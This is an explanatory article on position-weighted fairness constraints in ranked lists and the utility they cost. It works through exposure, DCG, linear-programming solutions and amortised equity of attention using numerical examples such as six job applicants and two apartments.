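# Position-weighted fairness constraints in rankings and their cost in utility

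## How a ranked list distributes attention

Search engines, hiring sites and recommender systems answer a request with a ranked list, and readers look mostly at the top. A high place benefits whoever holds it, since an applicant whom no employer notices gets no interview. A position-weighted fairness constraint governs how a ranking system distributes this advantage. It gives each place in the list a weight for the attention it presumably gets, adds up the weights for each person or group, and requires the totals to meet some standard, such as equality between men and women. Meeting the standard usually means moving less relevant items up and more relevant ones down, which makes the list less useful to its readers. This loss, called the cost in utility, can be almost nothing or most of the list's value, depending on the rule and the items.

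Attention falls steeply down a ranked list. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that the first result on Google Search receives about 30% of clicks and the first page about 90%, though these figures are older and cover only one search engine. More important for fairness, the pattern largely persists when the same results are shown in reverse order. Readers favour the top result partly because it is at the top, which researchers call position bias.

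### Relevance, position weights and utility

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine a hiring site with six applicants for a software engineering job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A relevance score measures how well an item answers the query. Here, a score of 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who run the search would find the applicant relevant. A working site would estimate relevance with a statistical model, but the example assumes the scores are exact. The groups differ by 0.03 on average, and Singh and Joachims remark that gender bias among 3% of the employers could explain the whole difference.

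The position weight of place j, written v_j, represents how much attention that place gets. The usual formula is v_j = 1/log2(1+j), which gives the top place a weight of 1 and sets the others relative to it. For six places, the weights are 1, 0.631, 0.5, 0.431, 0.387 and 0.356. Dividing each weight by their sum gives that place's share of all attention, which is about 30% for the first place, 19% for the second and 11% for the last.

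The logarithm comes from a measure of search quality. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, wanted to credit search engines for putting the best documents first. They reasoned that a reader is less likely to examine a document far down the list because of the time and effort it takes and what the reader has already learned. They thought dividing a document's score by its rank was too harsh, so they divided it by the logarithm of the rank. With base 2, a document at position 1,024 keeps a tenth of its value. Their version left the first place undiscounted because the logarithm of 1 is zero, and later authors avoid this special case by adding 1 to the rank. The choice of the logarithm was practical. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, noted that nobody had yet given a sound theoretical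 reason for it beyond its smooth decline. Its fit to real readers is also open to doubt.

The discounted cumulative gain, or DCG, is the sum of each item's relevance multiplied by the weight of its position. For the six applicants in order of relevance, the sum is 0.80 × 1 + 0.79 × 0.631 + … = 2.581. Some authors first replace each relevance score r with 2^r − 1, so that highly relevant items count for more. The normalised version, NDCG, divides a list's DCG by the highest DCG that any order of the same items could achieve, so it cannot exceed 1. The base of the logarithm cancels out in this division.

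DCG with unstretched scores also serves as a measure of utility, meaning the value of a ranking to its readers. The order with the highest utility is always the one that sorts items by relevance, whatever the weights, provided they fall from top to bottom. To see why, suppose a list places item b above item a although a is more relevant. Swapping the two raises utility by

(relevance of a − relevance of b) × (weight of the upper place − weight of the lower place),

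and both brackets are positive. A swap therefore improves any list that contains such a pair, and the sorted list contains none. Information retrieval, the field that studies search, calls this the Probability Ranking Principle.

The same product gives the utility lost in a swap made for fairness. If the best man and the best woman trade places 1 and 4, readers lose 0.03 × 0.569, or about 0.017, which is 0.7% of the list's utility. The swap moves 0.569 of position weight from the men to the women, more than a quarter of the men's total. When scores are close, a large shift in attention can cause very little loss of utility.

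### Who gets the exposure

An item's exposure is the weight of its position. Sorting the six applicants by relevance puts the three men first, and their total exposure is 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131. The women's total is 0.431 + 0.387 + 0.356 = 1.174. The women get 45% less exposure than the men, while their average relevance is 4% lower.

Singh and Joachims put this gap at 30% in their introduction, but their weights give 45%. The base of the logarithm can't explain the discrepancy, because changing it multiplies both groups' totals by the same number. A later calculation in the same paper agrees with 45%. In that calculation, the men-first list gives men 1.7483 times as much exposure per unit of relevance as women. Multiplying this by the ratio of the groups' average relevance, about 1.04, gives 1.82, which is also the ratio of their total exposures, 2.131 to 1.174. The 30% may have originally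 been the absolute difference between the groups' average exposures, which are 0.71 for men and 0.39 for women.

An obvious remedy is to require a balance of men and women near the top. Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, state an equal-representation rule under which, for every k, neither of two groups may hold more than half of the first k places, rounded up. The first k places are called a prefix, and a limit on how many members of a group may appear in a prefix is a count cap. The men-first list breaks the cap at the second place, while the order man, woman, man, woman, man, woman satisfies it in every prefix.

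The men's places in that alternating list have a total weight of 1.887 and the women's 1.418, so the women still get 25% less exposure. Most of the gap comes from the first two places. The first outweighs the second by 0.369, while the third outweighs the fourth by only 0.069 and the fifth outweighs the sixth by 0.031. The count cap requires one man and one woman in each of these pairs but doesn't specify who comes first. Even if women lead the second and third pairs, they get 15% less exposure than the men, and no list that obeys the cap comes closer to equality.

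The order man, woman, woman, woman, man, man divides position weight more evenly. The men's places are worth 1.743 and the women's 1.562, a gap of 10%. The count cap forbids this order because three of the first four applicants are women. A weighted cap limits the total position weight that a group may hold in a prefix. Mehrotra and Vishnoi obtain it from the count cap by multiplying each place by its v_j before adding. A weighted cap of 1.75 on the full list of six would accept this order and reject the alternating one, which the count cap allows.

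Sapiezynski and colleagues make the general objection: methods built on counts treat different orders alike as long as each prefix contains enough members of the minority. A ten-item list in Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika (2021), in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, shows how much can slip through. Four of the ten items belong to the protected group, the one the rule should shield from disadvantage, and they stand at places 2, 5, 9 and 10. One measure in the survey compares the group's share of the first five and first ten places with its share of the whole list. It finds 40% each time and so registers no unfairness at all. By position weight, however, the group's average exposure is 18% below that of the other items. (The survey itself gives 25%, having multiplied each weight by the item's score.)

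### Randomised rankings and the placement matrix

No single order of the six applicants gives men and women the same exposure. Whichever group holds the first place gets at least 1.743 of the total exposure of 3.305, even if its other two members are fifth and sixth, where the weights are lowest. To bring the groups closer to equal exposure, a ranking system has to vary the order. A randomised ranking is a probability distribution over orderings, from which the system draws one for each reader. Suppose the system tosses a coin and shows either the men first or the women first, with each group in order of relevance. An item's exposure is its average position weight over the possible draws. The best man and the best woman are each first half the time and fourth half the time, so each gets an exposure of 0.715. Each group's total is 1.652.

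Listing a probability for every ordering soon becomes impractical, since twenty items have more than two quintillion orderings. The placement matrix P is a much smaller table. Its entry P_ij is the probability that item i appears at position j, so twenty items need only 400 entries. Each row sums to 1 because every item appears somewhere, and each column sums to 1 because every position holds exactly one item. Under the coin toss, the best man's row has 1/2 in each of columns 1 and 4 and zeros elsewhere.

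If v is the column of position weights, the product Pv is the list of all the items' exposures. If u is the column of relevance scores and u' the same numbers written as a row, then

utility = u'Pv,

which is short for multiplying each relevance score by the item's exposure and adding up. Recent work uses the same algebra. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*, define utility as the product of relevance and exposure in just this sense. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, apply it to the other side of the market, comparing how useful the rankings are to different groups of readers.

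The formula shows why fairness and utility conflict. Readers want the most relevant items to get as much exposure as possible, but the constraint limits how that exposure can be distributed. Because utility and many fairness rules are linear in the entries of P, linear programming can find the best compromise.

The placement matrix P determines average exposure and utility, but not which lists readers actually see. With three items, for example, drawing evenly from all six orders produces the same P as drawing evenly from just the original order and its two rotations. In both cases, every item has a one-in-three chance of each place.

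### Three choices in every constraint

An exposure rule can compare groups or individuals. Singh and Joachims mostly compare groups, using the average exposure per member so that a group's size makes no difference. A group rule can still leave large gaps inside a group. Under the coin toss, the third-ranked man gets an exposure of 0.428, which is 40% less than the first-ranked man's 0.715, although their relevance differs by only 0.02. In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) compare individuals because position bias affects everyone on a list regardless of group. If each individual's attention is proportional to relevance, each group's is too, but attention can be proportional between groups without being proportional between individuals.

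A fairness constraint must also define a fair share of exposure. Equal exposure requires groups to have the same average exposure per item, regardless of relevance. Merit-proportional exposure requires exposure to be proportional to relevance. For the six applicants, the two requirements nearly coincide, since proportionality would give the women 4% less exposure than the men. They differ substantially when one group is much more relevant than the other. Sorting by relevance satisfies neither requirement. The last applicant is 6% less relevant than the first but gets 64% less exposure.

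Biega and colleagues generally favour giving attention in proportion to relevance, but they allow that equal attention may be better when people suspect that the relevance scores are biased and cannot correct the bias. Proportional attention carries any error in the scores over into the exposure that people supposedly deserve. They say the same of a list that answers no query, such as the candidates in an election.

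The remaining decision is whether the rule must hold in each ranking or only on average. With the coin toss, men and women have identical exposure on average, but in every list a reader sees, one group has 45% less exposure than the other. Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026), in *Scoring Is Not Enough*, measure unfairness within each drawn ranking and then average the results, because a single query produces a single list. Some earlier authors average exposure first, which suits a long session in which the system draws many rankings for the same query. By the first method, the coin toss is as unfair as always putting the men on top, while by the second it is perfectly fair.

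A rule can also apply to the exposure that people accumulate over many rankings, possibly for different queries and with different relevance scores. This is called amortised fairness. Biega and colleagues adopt it because equally relevant people cannot share a place, so no single ranking can treat them all alike. Unlike fairness on average, it concerns the exposure that people have actually received. If two employers search in turn and a coin toss decides each order, the same group comes first both times with a probability of one half. A system that tracks past exposure can show the men first to one employer and the women first to the other, which guarantees equal totals.

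### Measuring the cost

Utility loss is the best utility without the fairness constraint minus the best utility with it, usually given as a percentage of the former. Without a constraint, the sorted list has the best utility, 2.581. Under the equal-count cap, the best list alternates men and women, starting with a man, and has a utility of 2.577, a utility loss of 0.16%. The table compares this list with the others, using M for a man and W for a woman.

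| Ranking | Men's exposure | Women's exposure | Gap | Utility | Below the best | Obeys the count cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M M M W W W | 2.131 | 1.174 | 45% | 2.581 | 0 | no |
| M W M W M W | 1.887 | 1.418 | 25% | 2.577 | 0.16% | yes |
| M W W W M M | 1.743 | 1.562 | 10% | 2.572 | 0.35% | no |
| Coin toss: men first or women first | 1.652 | 1.652 | none on average | 2.567 | 0.56% | no |

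The coin toss achieves equal exposure with a utility loss of 0.56%, but a better mixture of orderings achieves it with a smaller loss, so 0.56% overstates the loss that the constraint requires. These percentages are small because the applicants are so alike, and they shouldn't be taken as typical. Even the list in exactly the wrong order, with 0.75 at the top and 0.80 at the bottom, keeps 98.4% of the best utility.

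A loss can also look small because the list is long. Wang and colleagues proved that, as the number of items grows, NDCG with logarithmic weights tends to 1 for every ranking method. The weights decline so slowly that the long tail dominates the sum, and within the tail one place is worth almost as much as the next. The same paper also proves that NDCG can still be used to identify the better of two substantially different methods. However, the size of the difference in NDCG is a poor guide to how much better that method is. Many authors therefore report NDCG@k, which counts only the first k places.

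NDCG over the full list and NDCG over the first ten places can differ considerably on the same rankings. In *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026), a method that improves fairness by swapping neighbouring items kept full-list NDCG at 0.98 or more on every dataset, while top-ten NDCG fell as low as 0.82. The lowest values came from datasets with coarse scores. On those datasets, a variant that penalised swaps near the top more heavily restored top-ten NDCG to 1.00 at the same level of fairness.

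## Equal or merit-proportional exposure by linear programming

Singh and Joachims find the best compromise between fairness and utility by linear programming. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknown quantities under restrictions that are also weighted sums, and standard software solves such problems exactly. Here the unknowns are the entries of the placement matrix P, N² of them for N items. The program is

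maximise u'Pv

subject to these conditions:

- every row and every column of P sums to 1
- every entry of P lies between 0 and 1
- f'Pv = 0

The conditions on rows, columns and entries make P a valid table of probabilities, and the equation f'Pv = 0 expresses the fairness rule. Since Pv lists the items' exposures, f'Pv is the sum of each item's exposure times its entry in f. The entries of f are positive for one group and negative for the other, so the equation requires the two groups' weighted totals to cancel. With more than two groups, each pair has its own equation.

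Taturyan and colleagues call the linear program seminal, and *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) still uses a version of it, which guarantees each group a minimum exposure rather than equal exposure. A minimum is also a linear constraint, so the same software can solve this version.

### Three fairness rules in the same form

Call the groups A and B, with n_A and n_B members. Equal exposure, which Singh and Joachims call demographic parity, requires that

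(total exposure of A)/n_A − (total exposure of B)/n_B = 0.

Each entry f_i of f multiplies the exposure of item i, and it equals 1/n_A if i is in A and −1/n_B if i is in B.

Merit-proportional exposure, the "disparate treatment" constraint, requires average exposure divided by average relevance to be the same in both groups. Group size cancels, leaving total exposure divided by total relevance. If R_A and R_B are the groups' total relevance, f_i is 1/R_A in group A and −1/R_B in group B.

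Click-proportional impact, or "disparate impact", requires the average clicks each group gains from exposure to be proportional to the group's average relevance. Singh and Joachims assume that a reader clicks on an item if she looks at it and finds it relevant, so an item's expected clicks equal its exposure times its relevance. This adds a factor of u_i to the previous formula, so f_i becomes u_i/R_A in group A and −u_i/R_B in group B.

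The click rule is closer to equal exposure than to merit-proportional exposure. Within each group the fractions u_i/R_A add up to 1, so the rule compares two weighted averages of exposure, with more weight on the more relevant members. It doesn't require extra exposure for the more relevant group. Its entries for the six job applicants are close to those for equal exposure.

| Rule | f for the three men | f for the three women |
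|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | −0.333, −0.333, −0.333 |
| Merit-proportional exposure | 0.412, 0.412, 0.412 | −0.427, −0.427, −0.427 |
| Click-proportional impact | 0.337, 0.333, 0.329 | −0.338, −0.333, −0.329 |

These figures use relevance scores of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 for the men and 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77 for the women. Singh and Joachims print scores of 0.81 to 0.76 in their experiments and 0.80 to 0.75 in their introduction, but only the scores used here reproduce their DCG of 3.8193 for the sorted list and their disparity ratio of 1.7483.

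All three rules also work for individuals, treated as groups of one. Equal exposure gives every applicant the same exposure. Merit-proportional exposure becomes the individual rule that Biega and colleagues proposed. Under the click rule, u_i/R_A equals 1, so relevance cancels out and everyone must again have the same exposure. Singh and Joachims doubted that the individual click rule made sense, because it would require a system to rank people uniformly at random or in some equivalent way.

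### From probabilities to orderings

The program's solution is a table of probabilities, and a website has to show somebody an actual list. The Birkhoff-von Neumann theorem guarantees that every valid placement matrix is a mixture of orderings. The proof also supplies a procedure for finding one:

1. Find an ordering that uses only positive entries of P, so that each item goes to a place it has some chance of getting. Such an ordering always exists.
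2. Take the smallest of the entries it uses. This is the probability of showing that ordering.
3. Subtract that probability from every entry the ordering uses. At least one entry becomes zero, and all the rows and columns still have equal sums.
4. Repeat until nothing is left.

The site then draws one of these orderings for each reader, with the probabilities from step 2. The procedure must end because every round removes at least one of the N² entries. It needs at most (N − 1)² + 1 orderings, because the last row and column of P follow from the others, which leaves (N − 1)² free entries, and a mixture in d dimensions needs at most d + 1 components. Six applicants need at most 26 of the 720 possible orderings, and twenty need at most 362.

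Mixing a few orderings is often enough. The valid placement matrices form a many-sided solid whose corners are the orderings, and without a fairness rule the best corner is the sorted list. With two groups, fairness adds one equation, which restricts the solutions to a flat slice through this solid. Each corner of the slice is either an ordering or a point on an edge between two orderings. A linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner, so two groups never need a mixture of more than two orderings.

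Computation time is more of an obstacle. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) notes that solving a linear program makes computation significantly less efficient. *Towards Efficient Pareto-optimal Utility-Fairness between Groups in Repeated Rankings* (2024) estimates that the decomposition's running time grows roughly as N⁵, so doubling the list multiplies the work by about 32. The same paper describes a faster method by Till Kletti and colleagues that reproduces the exposures with at most N orderings. It can ignore the rest of P because utility and fairness depend only on the exposures. For sites that show only the first k places, *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) shrinks the matrix to N rows and k columns, so showing ten of a thousand candidates takes 10,000 unknowns instead of a million.

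Whichever method the site uses to find its orderings, fairness holds only in expectation, because P describes averages over draws. If a coin toss decides whether men get places 1, 4 and 6 or places 2, 3 and 5, one group gets 15% less exposure than the other in each list. After 100 independent draws, the difference between the groups' average exposures would typically be about 1.6%. Singh and Joachims also recommend tying the draw to the reader's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same list again, but then exposure never evens out over one employer's repeated searches. Fairness in every drawn list and fairness in exposure summed over queries both need other methods.

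The constraints apply to average exposure within each query, which can be needlessly strict. If ten employers each want a different one of ten applicants and look only at the top place, sorting by relevance gives every employer the right applicant and every applicant one top place. Requiring equal exposure within each query would show each employer the right applicant only one time in ten, without increasing any applicant's total exposure. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) uses a similar example to show that constraints on every query can sharply reduce utility without benefiting any item.

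### Solving the six-applicant case

Singh and Joachims use natural logarithms, which give position weights of 1.4427, 0.9102, 0.7213, 0.6213, 0.5581 and 0.5139. These are the earlier base-2 weights multiplied by 1.4427, so percentages are unaffected. With the men first, the DCG is

0.82 × 1.4427 + 0.81 × 0.9102 + 0.80 × 0.7213 + 0.79 × 0.6213 + 0.78 × 0.5581 + 0.77 × 0.5139 = 3.8193.

(The totals here use unrounded weights.) Equal exposure requires each group to hold half the total weight, or 2.3838. The coin toss between men at 1, 4 and 6 and men at 2, 3 and 5 achieves this because each group gets both sets of places equally often. When the men hold places 1, 4 and 6, the DCG is

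0.82 × 1.4427 + 0.79 × 0.9102 + 0.78 × 0.7213 + 0.81 × 0.6213 + 0.77 × 0.5581 + 0.80 × 0.5139 = 3.8089.

When the women hold them, it is

0.79 × 1.4427 + 0.82 × 0.9102 + 0.81 × 0.7213 + 0.78 × 0.6213 + 0.80 × 0.5581 + 0.77 × 0.5139 = 3.7972.

The average is 3.8031, the value that Singh and Joachims report, and the utility loss is 0.42%.

No fair policy does better, which can be shown by splitting each applicant's relevance into the group's average and a deviation from it. The averages are 0.81 for men and 0.78 for women, and the deviations in each group are 0.01, 0 and −0.01. Under equal exposure, the averages always contribute (0.81 + 0.78) × 2.3838 = 3.7903. A policy can change only the contribution of the deviations, which is 0.01 times the difference between the combined exposure of the best applicant in each group and that of the worst in each group. This difference is largest when the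 two best share places 1 and 2 and the two worst share places 5 and 6. The deviations then add 0.0128, for a total of 3.8031.

Tossing a coin to put the men at either 1, 3 and 5 or 2, 4 and 6 gives the same placement matrix, in which each applicant spends half the time in each of two neighbouring places, and therefore the same utility. But the exposure gap within each list is 25% instead of 15%, so the choice of decomposition matters if individual lists also need to be fair.

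In this solution, the group rule mainly benefits the best woman. Compared with the sorted list, the women gain 0.690 of exposure in total, of which the best woman gets 80% and the third woman 3%. Within each group, the third-ranked applicant now has 54% less exposure than the first, although their relevance is only about 2% or 3% lower. The earlier coin toss, which puts all the men or all the women on top, would narrow this gap to 40%, but with these scores it would raise the loss from 0.42% to 0.54%. The optimal policy has the smaller loss because it concentrates each group's exposure on its best member. As a remedy, Singh and Joachims suggest adding constraints for other attributes or for individuals.

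Under merit-proportional exposure, the men should get 0.81/0.78 = 1.038 times as much exposure as the women. The coin achieves this ratio if it is biased to put the men in places 1, 4 and 6 in 61.6% of draws. The DCG is then 3.8044, a loss of 0.39%. Making exposure proportional to relevance for each individual raises the loss to 0.71%, close to the 0.76% loss from a completely random order.

### When one group is much less relevant

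Singh and Joachims change the example by lowering the women's relevance to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The sorted list now has a DCG of

0.82 × 1.4427 + 0.81 × 0.9102 + 0.80 × 0.7213 + 0.03 × 0.6213 + 0.02 × 0.5581 + 0.01 × 0.5139 = 2.5323.

Equal exposure takes no account of the difference between the groups, so the same coin toss remains optimal. It gives the best man and the best woman an exposure of 1.1765 each, the second-ranked pair 0.6713 each and the third-ranked pair 0.5360 each. The DCG is therefore

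(0.82 + 0.03) × 1.1765 + (0.81 + 0.02) × 0.6713 + (0.80 + 0.01) × 0.5360 = 1.9914,

a loss of 21%.

The two cases lie on one straight line. Equal exposure moves 0.690 of exposure from the men to the women, and each unit moved costs readers the difference between the groups' average relevance. Readers recover 0.0045 because the policy favours the best members of both groups. As long as the scores within each group are 0.01 apart, the loss is

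0.690 × (difference in average relevance) − 0.0045.

A difference of 0.03 gives 0.016, and a difference of 0.79 gives 0.541.

| Rule | DCG, similar groups | Loss | DCG, women's relevance near zero | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8193 | 0 | 2.5323 | 0 |
| Equal exposure | 3.8031 | 0.42% | 1.9914 | 21% |
| Merit-proportional exposure | 3.8044 | 0.39% | impossible | – |
| Click-proportional impact | 3.8031 | 0.42% | 2.1146 | 16% |

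The click rule loses less utility than equal exposure in the second case because the best woman now accounts for half of her group's relevance, so her exposure gets half the weight in the group's average. Under the optimal policy, she and the best man share the top two places, and the other two women remain in fifth and sixth place.

Equalizing exposure between similar groups also causes small losses outside ranking. *Signed Exposure* (2026) studies systems that select which people receive attention, without ordering them. Exposure parity reduced the yield by 0.2% to 2.3%, depending on how many people the system could select. The groups had different averages but overlapped substantially, so the last people selected from each were about equally promising.

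With equal exposure the loss can also approach 100%. Suppose all the relevant items belong to one group and the other group keeps growing. Equal average exposure then gives each relevant item the average weight of all the places in the list. Because position weights fall towards zero, that average and the utility do too, though slowly if the weights are logarithmic. If three equally relevant items share a list with irrelevant ones, the fair ranking has 78% of the best utility when the list has six places, 17% when it has a thousand and 8% when it has a million.

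### When merit-proportional exposure is impossible

Equal exposure is always possible because a uniformly random order achieves it, and the same order satisfies the click rule. Merit-proportional exposure is not always possible, because even ranking one group entirely above the other may not give it enough extra exposure to match its merit.

With three men and three women, the men's exposure is greatest when they hold the first three places. Their exposure is then 3.0743 and the women's is 1.6933, a ratio of 1.82. When the women come first, the ratio of men's to women's exposure is 0.55. Mixing the two lists in different proportions produces every ratio in between. Merit-proportional exposure is therefore possible exactly when the men's average relevance is between 0.55 and 1.82 times the women's.

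In the example with the less relevant women, the ratio of the men's relevance to the women's is 0.81/0.02, or 40.5. Even the list with all three men on top is unfair to the men by the merit-proportional standard, because the women get 22 times as much exposure per unit of relevance. *User Fairness, Item Fairness, and Diversity for Rankings in Two-Sided Markets* (2020), a later extension of the program, therefore defines when such constraints can be satisfied and notes that in some degenerate cases they cannot.

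For groups of different sizes, the general condition is

(average weight of the last n_A places)/(average weight of the first n_B places) ≤ (average relevance of A)/(average relevance of B) ≤ (average weight of the first n_A places)/(average weight of the last n_B places).

Singh and Joachims define a group's exposure as an average, but they write this condition with total weights. Totals and averages give the same condition only when the groups are the same size. For groups of 15 and 10 items, the correct range is 0.53 to 1.72, while totals would give 0.79 to 2.58.

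The range of possible exposure ratios between the groups narrows as lists grow, because logarithmic weights become nearly flat. With a hundred items in each group, the range is only 0.66 to 1.51, so a group that is twice as relevant on average can't get twice the average exposure. This limit depends heavily on the assumed weights. If only the first ten positions count and each group has at least ten items, either group can take all the exposure, and any ratio is possible.

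When a constraint cannot be satisfied, Singh and Joachims suggest adding items from neither group, or more items from the more relevant one. Neutral items help because they can fill the middle of the list and push the groups further apart. Adding 94 of them raises the six applicants' upper limit from 1.82 to 4.72, but reaching 40.5 would take a list of more than a hundred quadrillion items. Adding men lowers the limit, because a larger group has to occupy lower places too. With 97 men and three women, it is 1.40.

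### A test on news articles

Singh and Joachims also tested the three rules on ratings by real readers. They sampled 25 articles on the topic "people" from the Yow news recommendation dataset, 15 from one of its two largest sources and 10 from the other, and treated the sources as the groups. They divided the readers' 1-to-5 ratings by 5 to get relevance scores and added a little random noise to break ties.

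Sorting by relevance put the smaller group's first article in fifth place. Equal exposure moved it up to first or second, and the solution was almost a single fixed ordering apart from some randomness at the top of the list. The sorted list already came close to satisfying merit-proportional exposure, so that rule had very little effect on DCG. The click rule greatly reduced the disparity in clicks, and it lowered DCG more than merit-proportional exposure did but less than equal exposure.

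This order of costs fits the way the rules treat relevance, but the test used a single draw of 25 articles for one topic. With other articles, the sorted list might have been far from merit-proportional. The test also used the same ratings to build and judge the rankings, and it relied on assumed logarithmic weights instead of measurements of where readers looked.

### Why proportional?

Merit-proportional exposure reduced utility the least of the three rules wherever it was possible. However, Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, object that nobody has given a principled reason why exposure should be proportional to relevance and not, say, to its square. They also show that the rule can leave an item worse off than a random ranking would.

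Their example has two users and two items, and only the top place gets any attention. Item 1 has a relevance of 0.8 to the first user and 0.5 to the second. Item 2 has 0.3 and 0.4. Sorting by relevance puts item 1 on top for both users, with a utility of 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.30, and item 2 gets no exposure. The items' total relevance is 1.3 and 0.7, so merit-proportional exposure divides the two top places in the same ratio and gives item 2 an average of 0.7 places. Showing item 2 to the second user 70% of the time loses the least utility, because that user values the two items almost equally. Utility falls to 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 1.23, a loss of 5%.

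Item 2 now has its full share of exposure and can expect 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 clicks. Ranking the items at random, with a fair coin toss for each user, would raise this to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.35 but lower the utility to 1.00. In a more serious example from Saito and Joachims, a hiring site could satisfy an exposure rule perfectly while showing mostly men for high-paying jobs and women for low-paying ones. They propose that every item should do at least as well as under random ranking, and that no item should gain by swapping positions with another.

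## Attention balanced over many rankings

Linear programming finds a fair mixture of orderings for each query without accounting for earlier rankings. Biega and colleagues add up the attention that each person has received in all past rankings and order the next list to reduce the imbalances. Singh and Joachims fix the fairness rule and maximize utility, whereas Biega and colleagues limit the loss of utility in each ranking and get as close to fairness as they can within that limit.

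### Equity of attention

Equity of attention means that each individual receives exposure in proportion to their merit. No single ranking of the six job applicants can achieve this, because the most relevant applicant deserves only 7% more attention than the least relevant, but first place gets nearly three times as much as last.

The amortised version applies the same rule to totals. If A_i is the attention person i has accumulated over all rankings so far and R_i is their accumulated relevance, then A_i/R_i must be the same for everyone.

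Biega and colleagues scale attention and relevance so that each adds up to 1 in every ranking. The grand totals are then equal, and proportionality simply means that A_i = R_i. In other words, R_i is the attention that person i deserves. They measure the departure from this ideal as

unfairness = |A_1 − R_1| + |A_2 − R_2| + … + |A_n − R_n|.

When the six applicants are listed in order of relevance, unfairness is 0.303 after one search and grows by another 0.303 each time the site shows the same list. Because of the scaling, the deserved attention for each search adds up to one unit, even if all the results are poor. The measure also doesn't depend on how the shortfalls are spread, so one person who is short by 10 counts as much as ten people who are each short by 1.

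Perfect balance may be impossible even in the long run. If the same query repeats, people can receive the total attention they deserve only if, for every k, the k most relevant people together deserve no more attention than the first k positions receive. This condition fails when relevance is more concentrated than attention.

### Reordering under a quality threshold

When a new query arrives, the method solves an integer program, which is a linear program whose unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknown X_ij equals 1 if person i goes to position j and 0 otherwise. The program is

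minimise the sum over all i and j of |A_i + v_j − (R_i + r_i)| × X_ij

subject to these conditions:

- every row and every column of X sums to 1
- NDCG@k is at least θ

Here A_i and R_i are the totals before the new ranking, and v_j is the share of attention that goes to position j. Everything inside the absolute value is known in advance, so the objective is a weighted sum. The placement matrix X holds one ordering instead of probabilities. NDCG uses the system's own relevance order as the ideal and 2^r − 1 as the scores.

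With θ = 1, the program can only rearrange people whose scores are tied. With θ = 0, it can use any order. Each person has a claim of R_i + r_i − A_i, the attention they would need from the new ranking for their total attention to equal R_i + r_i. Sorting people from largest claim to smallest minimises the sum of the differences, because it gives the largest weights to the largest claims.

Before the first ranking, no item has received any attention, so each item's claim to attention is just its relevance score. Sorting by relevance is therefore also the fairest order. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) proves this for a single list in which every item is either relevant or irrelevant. By this measure, fairness and utility start to conflict only at the second ranking.

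The program has n² unknowns, which is too many for a site with millions of listings. Biega and colleagues therefore reorder only 100 candidates at a time. These are the k most relevant candidates, which ensure that some order meets the threshold, and those with the largest claims among the rest. Newcomers need no special treatment because they start with a claim near zero, between the people who have had too much attention and those who have had too little.

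### Four searches for an apartment

Suppose the same search keeps returning two apartments, a red one with a relevance of 0.51 and a blue one with 0.49. Logarithmic weights, scaled to add up to 1, give the top place 0.613 of the attention and the second place 0.387. The table shows the unfairness each order would produce and which order the program picks.

| Search | Unfairness with red on top | Unfairness with blue on top | Choice | Red's surplus afterwards |
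|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.246 | red | 0.103 |
| 2 | 0.413 | 0.040 | blue | −0.020 |
| 3 | 0.166 | 0.286 | red | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.373 | 0.080 | blue | −0.040 |

After the first search, red has 0.103 more attention than it deserves and blue has 0.103 less. Putting blue on top in the second search nearly cancels this. Red's relevance entitles it to the top place 54% of the time, so strict alternation slightly favours blue, and red falls 0.02 further behind with every pair of searches. To make up for this, red comes first in both the eleventh and twelfth searches.

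If red had stayed on top throughout, unfairness after four searches would be 0.825 instead of 0.080. Alternating lowers NDCG only slightly, to 0.989 for the lists with blue on top. A threshold of 0.98 allows these lists, but 0.99 rules them out, and unfairness then grows by 0.206 with every search. The threshold limits how much any reader loses without limiting unfairness.

### Tests on synthetic data and Airbnb listings

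Biega and colleagues tried two non-logarithmic models of attention. In the singular model, the top result gets all the attention, as when a ride-hailing app offers a single driver. In the geometric model, each place gets half as much attention as the one above it, and places below the fifth get none. They computed NDCG over only the top place in the first model and over the top five in the second. They plotted their results as curves, so the exact figures for synthetic data below are derived from the experimental set-up.

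The synthetic rankings each had 100 people. When all the scores were equal and only the top place counted, showing the same list every time added 1.98 to unfairness with each ranking. The program instead gave each person one turn at the top. Unfairness after m rankings was then 2m(100 − m)/100, so it rose to 50 after 50 rankings and returned to zero after 100. NDCG stayed at 1 because everyone was tied.

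When scores fell linearly, none were tied, and any improvement in fairness reduced utility. Thresholds below 0.8 still led to less unfairness than sorting by relevance.

When scores fell exponentially, a threshold of 0.5 or more prevented any change in the singular model. Each score was about half the one above it, so after the stretching, the second person's score was only 46% of the first's. When only the top place counts, the NDCG threshold sets a minimum relevance for holding it. Anyone below that minimum gets no attention no matter how often the query is repeated, so their shortfall grows without limit.

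With the same exponential scores under the geometric model, attention and relevance fell at nearly the same rate, so sorting by relevance produced an unfairness of only about 0.06 per ranking, compared with 1 in the singular model. With any threshold below 1, the program kept the relevance order most of the time. It changed the order only when people below fifth place had built up a large enough shortfall in attention.

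The same θ can therefore be very strict or have no effect, depending on the scores. A threshold of 0.5 kept the order of the exponential list fixed, while a threshold of 0.98 on the full list of six job applicants would allow every order.

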